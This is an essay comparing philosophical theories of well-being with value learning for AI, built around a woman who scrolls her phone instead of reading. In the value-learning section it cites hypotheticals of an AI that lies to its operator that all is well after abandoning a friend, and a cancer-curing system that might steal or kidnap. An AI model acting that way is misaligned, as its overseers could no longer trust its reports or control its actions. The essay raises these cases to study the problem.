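# Is specifying what is good for a person as hard as value learning for advanced AI?

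## The two problems and what "equally hard" could mean

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means to something else. The usual contrast is with money, which may pay for things that make a life go well but is not good for a person in itself. Philosophers have disagreed about what well-being consists of since ancient Greece, and more recently economists and psychologists have tried to measure it.

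Value learning, a much younger project, aims to build an AI system that learns what people value and acts on it, so that nobody has to write out the system's goals by hand. Both projects start from what people choose, say and feel, and try to derive from it a statement of what is worth promoting. They may therefore seem equally hard, but "equally hard" can mean several things.

Suppose a woman named Mara scrolls on her phone every night, says each morning that she wants to read instead, and reports enjoying both. Her choices show a preference for scrolling (a revealed preference), but she says she prefers reading (a stated preference). A friend who wanted what is good for Mara would have to decide how to interpret this evidence, and so would an AI assistant that ran her phone.

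### Three theories of well-being

Being good for someone is different from being morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and may help others, though whether it is good for the giver remains an open question. Most discussions of what is good for a person use Derek Parfit's 1984 division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Not everyone accepts this division, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* offers a more expansive one, but Parfit's remains the standard starting point.

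Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, thought the value of a pleasure depended on its duration and intensity. Knowing that Mara enjoys both activities is therefore not enough to tell which is better for her. A hedonist would also need to know how much she enjoys each and how each affects her mood the next day.

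The standard counterexample to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives a person whatever experiences they think most valuable, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their life without their knowing they are plugged in. Hedonism implies that plugging in would make the person's life go better. Many people think it would be a mistake, because they want to write the novel, not just have the impression of writing it. Hedonists reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so believing that real achievement matters for its own sake may itself be a habit that brings more pleasure. According to the encyclopedia entry, the experience machine alone is not enough reason to dismiss hedonism.

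Desire theories say that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists did much to make this view dominant, since pleasure is hard to measure and choices are easy to observe. The difficulty is to say which desires count, and philosophers have revised the theory several times in response to counterexamples:

- If every fulfilled desire adds to well-being, it would be good to take up Parfit's imaginary drug. The drug gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong craving each morning that the addict can always satisfy for free.
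- Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole deals with the drug, because most people want not to be addicts. It fails for an orphan who has grown up in a monastery and chooses to stay there because he has no idea what working as a cook or gardener would be like.
- Counting only informed preferences (what a person would want with relevant knowledge and sound reasoning) deals with the monk. It leaves John Rawls's case of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass.

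Some philosophers accept that a life of counting grass would be best for her. Others conclude from the case that wanting something cannot be what makes it good. People usually want to write a great novel because they think it is worth writing, and Mara would probably say something similar about reading.

These revisions have different implications for Mara. A simple count of fulfilled desires favours the phone, since she satisfies an urge with every swipe. Giving priority to her desires about her life as a whole favours the book. On an informed-preference theory, the answer depends on what she would want if she knew, say, how she would feel after a month of either. Using informed preferences is a form of idealisation, which means replacing a person's actual attitudes with those they would have under improved conditions.

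On an objective list theory, some things, typically including knowledge, friendship and health, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. If reading brings Mara more knowledge than scrolling does, that counts in favour of reading, however she feels about it. The usual objection is that this is elitist. Suppose novels bore Mara and she has only been repeating what her mother used to say. It is odd to insist that an hour of boredom with a classic did her good. Hybrid theories avoid this result by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Moorhouse, Plant and Houlden, in an overview for the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, describe another difficulty. If the items on the list have something in common, that feature could replace the list, and if they don't, it is hard to explain why these items are on it.

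The dispute matters less in practice than one might expect, at least in ordinary cases. As Moorhouse and colleagues point out, someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. The theories disagree about marginal cases. For instance, a high income raises people's satisfaction with their lives more than it raises their moment-to-moment happiness. Mara's evenings are also a marginal case, and an assistant that made such decisions for millions of people would face many more.

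### Value learning as four tasks

Soares (2015) gave an early and influential statement of the AI problem in *The Value Learning Problem*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Soares imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. A clever enough system could work out that its makers did not want this, but that knowledge alone would not stop it. Similarly, humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. A safe system would therefore have to learn in detail what people value and also be built to act on what it learned.

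Four tasks are mixed together here:

- Specification: saying, or defining a procedure that finds, what the system should promote.
- Learning: working out from data what the specified target requires for particular people and situations.
- Adoption: getting the system actually to pursue the target, and not merely to represent it.
- Combination: putting together the values of many people who disagree.

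Philosophers of well-being work almost entirely on specification, and researchers who run surveys or study choices contribute something to learning. Nothing in their work corresponds to adoption, since a theory of well-being can be true even if nobody acts on it.

Value learning raises difficulties familiar to philosophers. Soares describes an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use the resources it saves to benefit the operator, and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may be happier with the lie, so a system that learns only from how people react to what they observe could learn to deceive them. This resembles the experience machine, because in both cases people care about what is actually happening, but the available evidence concerns how things seem to them.

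*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) divides the problem differently, into a normative problem of choosing the target, an epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what effects actions will have, and a dynamic problem that arises because the target changes over time. Such change complicates all four tasks. For example, using her phone may be part of the reason Mara likes it.

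How hard the tasks are also depends on how much a system has to learn. Ambitious value learning aims at a full utility function, which scores every outcome by how good it is, so that a system could make the world better for people than they could make it themselves. *What is ambitious value learning?* presents this as an answer to the specification problem only. To isolate that problem, it assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment with false memories and see what they do. Even then, a system needs a model of people's mistakes to do better than they do for themselves. A commenter on the essay suggested starting from what people say about how they want their lives to go. Another replied that this assumes people are not mistaken when they say such things, and the first conceded that he was almost certainly mistaken when he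 said them. The same assumption would settle Mara's case in favour of her morning self.

Narrow value learning aims only to learn the goals of one task. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives the example of a system that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and does not want to inconvenience anyone. Such a system could learn that Mara wants her phone locked at ten tonight without learning what is good for her. The ambitious version would have to settle which activities people "really want to pursue vs. enjoying in the moment", and the essay expresses doubt that there is always a single fact about what a person wants in such cases. Narrow learning might still achieve a lot, because people have clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of the AI systems they use. The essay leaves open whether it could ever be enough for systems that plan much better than humans.

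### Why preferences looked too thin

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argued that the standard concept of a preference leaves out too much, although a person's preferences are the obvious candidate for what a value learner should learn. In economics and decision theory, a preference is in effect a function that takes the state of a person and the world and returns a choice between options. Economists like this definition because it lets them model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. Sotala gave four arguments that a value learner needs those reasons.

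People have inner conflicts that a record of their choices doesn't show. In one psychological test, children can point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five and so get two, but it would be perverse to conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Wanting and liking also depend on different processes in the brain, so a person can crave something without enjoying it. Nor does a record of preferences explain how a person's values develop.

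Sotala's remaining argument, about new situations, uses a legal example. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. A system that had stored only the old preference, without the reasons behind it, could not have reached that judgement.

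Sotala proposed instead that human values are concepts that have become associated with positive or negative feelings through past rewards. The proposal gives more weight to liking than to wanting, on the intuition that what people like is closer to what is truly important to them. That is already a step towards a somewhat hedonist theory of well-being. Sotala called the proposal a preliminary conjecture and acknowledged that it did not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires (desires about what to desire), as Mara does at night.

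The criticism has since become common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) follows Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in calling the dominant approach "preferentist", meaning that it assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that aligning AI with data about them is a sound way to make it safe. Economists had earlier tried to repair similar assumptions, some by excluding choices made under the influence of addiction and others by correcting preferences for known biases. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that every such repair brings in a normative concept that the preferences do not contain. The objection seems right for Mara, because nothing in the record of her choices marks the scrolling as a lapse.

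### What an AI system could align with

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) sets out six things an AI system might align with, and the list is still widely used. The table applies it to an assistant on Mara's phone.

| Target | What the assistant would do for Mara | Does it need an account of her good? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lock the phone at ten if she says so, emergency calls included | No |
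| Expressed intentions | Lock the feeds and let the calls through | Only if her request refers to her good |
| Revealed preferences | Keep the feed coming | Not to apply it, though perhaps to justify it |
| Informed preferences | Whatever she would want if she were rational and informed | It needs a standard for correcting her wants |
| Interests | Whatever is best for her, objectively speaking | Yes |
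| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her lights or society's | Yes, if those values include people's well-being |

Gabriel finds fault with each entry on the list in turn. Following instructions literally leads to the fate of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Intentions may rest on false beliefs or aim at harm. Revealed preferences are flawed because people choose things that hurt them, have preferences about how others should live, and learn to want little when they have had little. It is also unclear why a system should be guided by people's behaviour at all. Informed preferences remove some of these errors, but only by filtering what people actually want, and a fully informed person can still have self-destructive aims.

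Gabriel is fairly optimistic about interests. He writes that the disagreement about well-being is "relatively narrow" because most people accept certain core elements, such as health, security and social relationships. Agreement on these elements is plausible, but it does not settle how an assistant should trade one against another. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem with a well-known proposal to make assistants helpful, honest and harmless. The proposal relies on promoting human interests but never defines them. If well-being has several parts, a person's wishes can conflict with their long-term health, and an assistant needs some way to decide between them.

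The list does not end with interests, because an act such as theft can be in a person's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel therefore prefers principles that people with different moral views could endorse through a fair process. This approach doesn't require finding the true moral theory first, but it still involves well-being, since the people taking part will need some view of what is good for them.

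### Four claims

"Equally hard" can now stand for at least four claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that the two problems share a step that stops philosophers and AI researchers for the same reason. Telling Mara's mistakes from her goals is a likely candidate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences come in layers, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. The paper adds that such difficulties are not unique to AI. Even so, two problems can share a step and differ greatly in everything else.

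A much stronger claim is that solving one problem would solve the other. If philosophers established that hedonism is true, a developer would still have to measure Mara's pleasure, get a system to pursue it rather than a proxy (a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters), and weigh her pleasure against other people's. Conversely, if a system reliably did what was best for Mara, philosophers who watched it might learn which things are good for her without learning why, and they want to know both. If the system instead reliably followed her instructions, they would not learn even which things are good for her.

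One problem could also be part of the other. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats them this way, using philosophical theories of well-being as a foundation for AI that helps people flourish. If working out what is good for a person is part of value learning, then value learning is at least as hard, and probably harder. Working out a person's good is part of the task when the target is people's interests, and for most versions of the target Gabriel calls values, but not when an assistant only has to lock a phone at ten.

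The remaining claim is that both problems need an equally exact answer. Philosophers will reject a theory of well-being over a single imaginary counterexample, such as the grass-counter. Mara's friend can manage with a rough idea of what is good for her, because Mara can refuse the novel or hand it back. A powerful system may have less room for error, since a goal that omits something people care about can lead it to sacrifice that thing entirely, as Soares warned. Value learning could then be the harder problem even if the question is the same. But if Mara can keep correcting the system, it might need a less exact answer than the philosophers do.

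## Philosophical arguments: what a better-informed person would want

The informed-preference theory, which bases a person's good on what they would want if they were better informed, is the closest of the main theories of well-being to value learning. A value learner that aims at more than a single task also has to correct what people actually want. A correction that worked would at least give developers a target, but philosophers have been proposing corrections since the nineteenth century without agreeing on one. Some of their difficulties arise only because they are trying to define a person's good, while others would also arise for anyone trying to help Mara.

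### From desires to an ideal adviser

The simplest desire theory equates what is good for people with what they want. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, show how it fails with the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass, thinking it contains water, when it contains bleach. The theory can also leave out things that would be good for a person who doesn't want them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes someone who would love pineapple but has never tried it and has no wish to.

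The obvious fix is to ask what the person would want if they were fully informed. That handles the bleach and the pineapple, but it can give the wrong answer when something is good for a person because of what they don't know. Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up the times, but a fully informed version of them would already know the times and have no desire to look them up. Similarly, a fully informed Mara would know how her novel ends and might have no interest in reading it.

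Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that information alone isn't enough. The informed person must also be able to understand the information, know from experience what each available life is like, and reason correctly about how to reach their goals. Each requirement makes the informed person less like the actual one. Shemmer gives the example of a labourer with little education whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. We can learn very little about what would be good for the labourer from the counterpart's wish to work on a hard theorem.

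Several philosophers therefore changed the question. Instead of asking what the informed version of a person would want for themselves, they asked what that version would want for the actual person. The informed Mara can recommend a novel that she has no wish to read. In 1995 Connie Rosati named such accounts "ideal advisor" theories, and they have a long history:

- Henry Sidgwick considered in 1874 the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him.
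- John Rawls (1971) added that the person should also consider what it would be like to carry out each plan.
- John Harsanyi, an economist, required in 1982 the greatest possible care in reasoning and "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice".
- Peter Railton (1986) made the move to advice. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

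The differences matter for Mara, who could have all the facts at eleven at night and still pick up the phone. Harsanyi's condition might exclude that choice, but only if someone can say which state of mind is most conducive to rational choice, and the dispute is already about whether to trust what she wants in the evening or what she wants in the morning.

An adviser also needs some standard for giving advice, and Shemmer argues that Railton's theory doesn't supply one. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, it doesn't follow that cleaning it is good for the neighbour, because John's wish serves John. An informed Mara could similarly want the actual Mara to read for reasons of her own. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would fix this but make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, which is what the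 theory was supposed to define. Shemmer tries a weaker requirement. The adviser should give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, because someone she has reason to trust could see the justification. For example, if the adviser had undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permitted but did not require, she could not simply tell the actual person to convert too. Shemmer concludes that even this version of the theory gives verdicts that clash with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

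Soares's cancer-curing system raised the same problem in practice, since it could know what its makers wanted without caring about it. Developers have to build a system that cares, whereas philosophers can stipulate that the adviser cares about Mara, although this makes their definition circular.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

In 1994 Sobel published four objections to full-information theories. One, as Muehlhauser and Williamson summarise it, is that a person's outlook changes over the years, so an informed Mara at thirty and an informed Mara at sixty may give different advice. Choosing one age as authoritative seems arbitrary. Combining the advice requires a rule for trading one version's wishes against another's, which is about as hard as comparing the well-being of two different people. All the informed versions might agree, but that is a substantial claim that needs defending.

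Two more objections concern amnesia. Sobel held that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. His example is a first kiss. It is hard to see how anyone could know what all their possible first kisses would be like, because after a few, the next would no longer feel like a first. The best remedy Sobel could find was for the adviser to live each life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser insane. Requiring a sane adviser would not help if anyone similar enough to Mara to speak for her would go mad, because she would then have no ideal adviser.

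The last objection is that an adviser who has got used to perfection may decide that the actual person would be better off dead. People might take a similar view of their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. The worry is that the adviser would be reacting to the contrast with their own life, which can make an ordinary life look terrible even when it is quite good.

In *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reconstructs the 1994 argument and finds that most of it depends on the premise that the procedure for judging lives must never err. Without that premise, an adviser may have incomplete information and may sometimes contradict itself. Gwern also dismisses the worries that the adviser would go mad or feel contempt for ordinary lives as anthropomorphism, because an ideal judge need not have human weaknesses. This seems too quick. The adviser's wishes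 were supposed to matter because the adviser is a version of Mara, and every human trait that a philosopher removes makes it harder to maintain that it is still a version of her.

Gwern's survey of the literature includes some more promising replies. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denied that an adviser has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it, since knowing what something is like is not the same as evaluating it. Both replies lower the standard that the adviser has to meet. That is easy to accept if the adviser's recommendations are only a guide to what is good for Mara, but harder if they define it, because then anything the adviser recommended by mistake would count as good for her.

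Rosati's objections concern the adviser's perspective. She holds that what is good for people must connect with what they care about, and that full information can break this connection. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand fully how this makes them feel. If the woman has none, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

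Rosati also doubted that the idea of such an adviser was coherent. Trying one flavour of ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes much, but deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly blind to them means choosing which sensibilities to develop. It takes a certain sort of person to appreciate each life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left from which to prefer one.

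Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require complete information. Rosati might accept a theory based on what the woman would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This reply helps with modest decisions. Someone advising Mara about her evenings needs to know how she sleeps and how she would feel after a month of reading, and can find out both without turning her into someone else. The perspective problem is more serious for a system that would reshape a whole life, which is the kind of system ambitious value learning is meant for.

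### Why correct desires at all?

David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?* raised a more basic objection. People charge the battery in a watch because a watch that works well is more likely to show the right time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Desire theorists believe that desires make things good for people, so Enoch asked why they would improve the desires. If the improvement is meant to bring desires closer to what is really good, then what is good doesn't depend on desires.

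Enoch accepted, for the sake of argument, that corrected desires give more plausible answers than actual ones. He thought this was a poor defence of correcting them, because a theorist who adjusts desires until the answers look right is relying on some other idea of what the right answers are. He made an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value. Sobel points out that this exception is large, since many leading defenders of idealised desires have presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

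Sobel's main reply is that the correction does track an independent fact, but the fact is what an option would be like, not how good it is. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse the person's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. They need no opinion about which flavour the person ought to prefer, because better conditions only give the person a more accurate impression of each flavour, and the person's own liking determines the result. Similarly, someone who wants a thing because of a false picture of it wants the thing they imagine, and in a sense doesn't want the real one. Sobel also doubts that anyone has rigged the theory, because a philosopher who wanted to guarantee particular answers would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

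This answers Enoch well, at least for matters of taste. But it makes the theory depend on what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of what each option would be like, and Sobel himself gave reasons in 1994 to doubt that anyone could have one. He acknowledges that his 2009 article does not remove those doubts.

The purpose of the correction also matters. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how differently idealisation can function in a desire theory. Telling someone that a glass contains bleach corrects a belief without changing their goals, but making them more empathetic, or giving them the memories of a thousand other lives, may change the goals themselves.

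### Choosing among idealisations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had been inclined to accept an idealised-desire theory of value, came to think that nothing settles which changes to a person the idealisation should allow. He begins by imagining a robot with the goal of making paperclips written in its memory. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and then check that the goal was still the same. In human beings, however, beliefs, habits and values are mixed together. The idealisation is supposed to turn this mixture into a coherent set of values, so there is no original set to check the result against.

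Carlsmith suspects that a fully informed version of himself, whom he calls "galaxy Joe", would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines galaxy Joe showing him an ideal world full of intricate patterns of light, bouncing off tiny machines that compute something for which Carlsmith has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith cannot see, or he may have become an alien who happens to have started out as Carlsmith. According to the theory, one of these descriptions should be right, but it is hard to say what could make it so.

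The problem arises even without vastly enhanced minds. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and it is unclear whether his idealised self should have read it. Similarly, after a year with a perfectly absorbing feed, Mara might come to think that scrolling was the best part of her life. That year could be seen as either relevant experience or damage.

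Carlsmith considers several ways to settle how a person should be idealised and finds a problem with each. The facts don't settle it, because people may end up with different values depending on the order in which they learn things, and because no amount of information determines which of two conflicting desires a person should give up. A person's own views about how to reflect don't settle it either, because people are often torn about that too, and someone might favour a way of reflecting that would keep them ignorant for ever. Asking which method they would choose after being idealised raises the same question of how to idealise them. It is also not enough that people who have gone through a method approve of it, since a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips might be very grateful for the brainwashing.

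Adding more checks does not solve the problem. If ten copies of Carlsmith spent a thousand years thinking about what he values, he would still wonder whether a hundred copies would have spotted a mistake, so at some point he has to trust a process that nobody has checked.

Some answers are still better than others. Different idealisations may agree on a great deal, and Carlsmith thinks few of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks. He concludes that a person can consult hypothetical selves but must decide how much authority to give them. This is reasonable advice for Mara, but it is much less helpful to the designer of an assistant, who has to decide which hypothetical Maras to consult before Mara has chosen any of them.

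### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who helped to start the field of AI safety, proposed that an advanced AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we want to be and had matured together for longer. The system would act on these wishes where they converge and hold back where they diverge, so the proposal relies on the hope that people's idealised selves will agree. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting point, in which an initial system would carry out the extrapolation once and the outcome could be a set of goals that people would be willing to give to a superintelligent machine.

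Muehlhauser and Williamson noticed that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) closely resembles ideal adviser theories. Working out the CEV of all humanity might require at least partly working out each individual's, which they call personal CEV. This is close to asking what an ideal adviser would want, so they examined whether Sobel's four objections to ideal adviser theories also apply to personal CEV.

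They begin by distinguishing an ideal adviser theory, which is meant to define what is good for a person, from personal CEV, which is only a method an AI could use to estimate this. A definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV has to be accurate enough for the future to turn out well, so some errors are tolerable.

The objections seem to apply here too. Mara's extrapolated wishes will vary with the moment the system starts from, so there will again be many voices. If a person can judge some lives only by living them, the system seems to need the amnesia procedure. Her extrapolated self might also decide that the actual Mara would be better off dead.

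Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with a parliamentary model adapted from an idea by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of Mara, starting from different times in her life and following different paths of development. Some of these versions would form a parliament, where they would vote and trade with one another. For example, a Mara who had become a devoted reader might concede weekday evenings in return for a phone-free Sunday.

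| Sobel's objection | Muehlhauser and Williamson's answer |
|---|---|
| Conflicting voices | Voting and trading combine them into one decision |
| Remembered lives differ from lived ones | No member has to live several lives and then remember them |
| The amnesia drives the adviser mad | The model uses no amnesia |
| The person seems better off dead | The objection plausibly keeps its force |

They admit that the outcome of a vote may be an inadequate account of what a person's good consists in. But they say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted, which seems fair.

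Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that their model leaves several things open. No member has lived all the possible lives, so members may overrate or underrate parts of their own. Someone has to choose the members, and if most of Mara's possible lives would drive her insane, a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad". Accurate simulations of people might also be moral agents to whom their creators would have obligations. Muehlhauser and Williamson claim only that a model that avoids three of the four objections gives some reason to expect that other promising models may turn up.

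Using a vote to settle conflicts between the voices is the least satisfying part, because the result depends on who gets a seat, how many votes each member has and which trades the rules allow. Carlsmith complains that advocates of such procedures rarely specify these rules, and he doubts that anyone could pick the best ones without making value judgements. A reader of the essay asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when few people think a vote is the final answer to conflicts between people.

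The distinction between defining and estimating does not remove this difficulty, because an estimate has to be an estimate of something. People can tell that a watch is fairly accurate because they have other ways of telling the time. If Mara's good is simply whatever her parliament decides, the parliament has to be right in every detail, and the problems of a definition return. If her good is something else, a developer needs some reason to think that the parliament's decisions come close to it. The developer has such a reason when every plausible theory of well-being implies the same answer, as with the bleach, but not in a marginal case like her evenings.

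Yudkowsky explained what he had been trying to do in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay. He imagined a philosophy student advising a chess programmer to have the program make good moves, meaning moves that are wise and well informed and won't later turn out to be mistakes. This is true, but the programmer can't use it, because they need a test that a computer can apply, such as whether a position counts as a win. With such a test and unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess, and real programs can approximate that. A specification of what is good for people would have to be computable in the same sense, even if no real computer could finish the calculation.

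He used the bleach to show what a computable version might look like:

1. The AI builds a model that predicts the person's decisions. If the model is accurate, it predicts that they will drink from the glass.
2. The AI separates the person's basic values from their beliefs about the world.
3. It replaces their beliefs with its own, more accurate ones, including the belief that the glass contains bleach.
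4. It runs the model again to find out what the person would choose, and gives them water.

Ideal advisers and Bostrom's parliament appealed to Yudkowsky because they sound like procedures of this kind. He acknowledged that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that getting coherent advice out of it "isn't a trivial problem".

He also replied to some of Sobel's objections. People typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as a gain of the same size. An adviser who kept this tendency would see an ordinary life as an enormous loss and might well conclude that the person was better off dead. But the tendency also makes people's choices inconsistent, so Yudkowsky argued that any coherent extrapolation would have to remove it. Sobel also suggested that people can judge some lives only by living them. Yudkowsky replied that if he were addicted to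 heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, and he didn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He preferred an extrapolation that judges future experiences by his current values.

That may be right for heroin, but it is a substantive choice about which version of a person has authority. It would also tend to keep Mara as she is. If a year of reading would improve her tastes, the change might not count as an improvement by her current values.

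The demand for a computable procedure makes the developer's task harder than the philosopher's in one respect. A philosopher can write "free of cognitive error" into a definition without saying what counts as an error, but a developer who wants to program the definition has to specify it. Language models have since learned to use such phrases without a formal definition, which makes Yudkowsky's demand less pressing, although a model could still misinterpret "error". The bleach case is unusually easy because the person wants water and is mistaken about a single fact. Mara, however, knows what is on her phone. To decide whether her scrolling reflects a value or a lapse, an AI would have to carry out the second step of Yudkowsky's procedure, a step he assumed without explaining how to do it.

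### Objective lists

Someone who believes in an objective list might think that philosophers could have avoided these problems. If knowledge and friendship are good for Mara whatever she wants, we don't need to ask what a hypothetical Mara would want for her. Enoch's watch example isn't a problem for this view either. An objective list theorist can say that careful reflection helps people discover what is good for them, just as a charged battery helps a watch show the time.

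These are real advantages, but someone has to write the list. Yudkowsky considered giving a superintelligent system a list of good things but rejected the idea, because human values are complex and whoever wrote the list might leave something out. He cited the philosopher William Frankena's long list of goods, none of which obviously reduces to the others. He preferred to have the system learn values from people and idealise them, so that it would also cover goods nobody had thought to ask for.

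Philosophers can't observe which goods belong on the list, so they consider cases such as the experience machine and ask what seems right on reflection. A developer who relied on their answers would therefore still depend on idealisation, though of the philosophers' judgements rather than Mara's desires. Many of Carlsmith's questions would still apply. For example, philosophers who reflected carefully could end up with different lists, and the developer would have to decide whose reflection to trust.

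The items also need weights, as Gabriel's core elements of well-being did. Without them, an assistant can't work out from the list how many messages from Mara's friends a chapter is worth. If the weights are the same for everybody, the theory doesn't account for differences between people. If they depend on what matters to Mara, the assistant has to find out what she cares about and which of her attitudes to trust.

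Subjective and objective theories of well-being may be less separate than they look. L. W. Sumner argued that objective theories cannot account for how well-being is relative to the person whose life it is. Sobel replied, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, that Sumner had neither drawn the line between the two kinds of theory satisfactorily nor shown that subjective theories were better. Almost three decades later, Wall and Sobel (2025) argued in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* that how we draw the line matters, because rival ways of drawing it classify theories differently and change the force of the classic arguments.

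Wall and Sobel's own proposal takes its name from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. They judge whether a theory is subjective by the role it gives "warrantless" attitudes in making things good for a person. A taste for butter pecan ice cream, for example, needs no justification, and nobody who has it is making a mistake.

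This distinction could also be useful to a value learner. If Mara likes reading the way people like butter pecan, her liking may itself make reading good for her, and an assistant mainly needs to detect it. If she likes reading because she believes it is worthwhile, that belief could be wrong, and the assistant would need some view about what is worthwhile, or at least a way to help her examine her own view. The assistant may not be able to tell which attitude she has from her behaviour, since both could lead her to pick up the same book.

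Many goods may have both subjective and objective value. *A robust hybrid theory of well-being* (Sobel and Wall) defends a theory that combines the two, arguing that purely objective theories leave out something that depends on the person's own attitudes. *Hybrid Goods* (Wall and Sobel, 2025) applies the idea to friendship and to Rawls's grass-counter. Part of the value of such goods comes from the person's favourable attitudes, and part from features that are good independently of those attitudes. Such a theory can explain why it matters both that Mara enjoys a friendship and that the friendship is a good one.

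It also means that an assistant would have to both learn her attitudes and have a defensible account of the objective goods. Even then, it might not be able to rank her options. Wall and Sobel discuss the difficulty of choosing between options that are good in ways that have no common measure. If an evening with a novel and an evening with a friend are like that, there may be no fact about which is better for Mara, and an assistant that ranked one above the other would be making up the ranking.

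## Mathematical results: what behaviour cannot reveal about goals

Yudkowsky's way of handling the glass of bleach requires an AI to separate what a person values from what they believe, but he left open how to do it. Machine learning researchers have studied much the same problem mathematically. Some of their results show limits on what anyone can work out about Mara's goals from her behaviour, however long they watch her.

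### Inferring goals from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that gives each situation or action a numerical score, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as -1. It is much less clear what reward function would teach a robot to scramble an egg. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches somebody who can already do a task and infers a reward function that would explain what they do.

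A system that only copies behaviour does badly when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant. An ant that had learned by imitation failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs, whereas one trained on an inferred reward function learned to crawl. Researchers have also inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

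Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. They want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy and whether it would make them better off. One team inferred the preferences of Danish car owners, who pay one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The team calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens. That conclusion relies on the assumption that people's choices reflect what is good for them.

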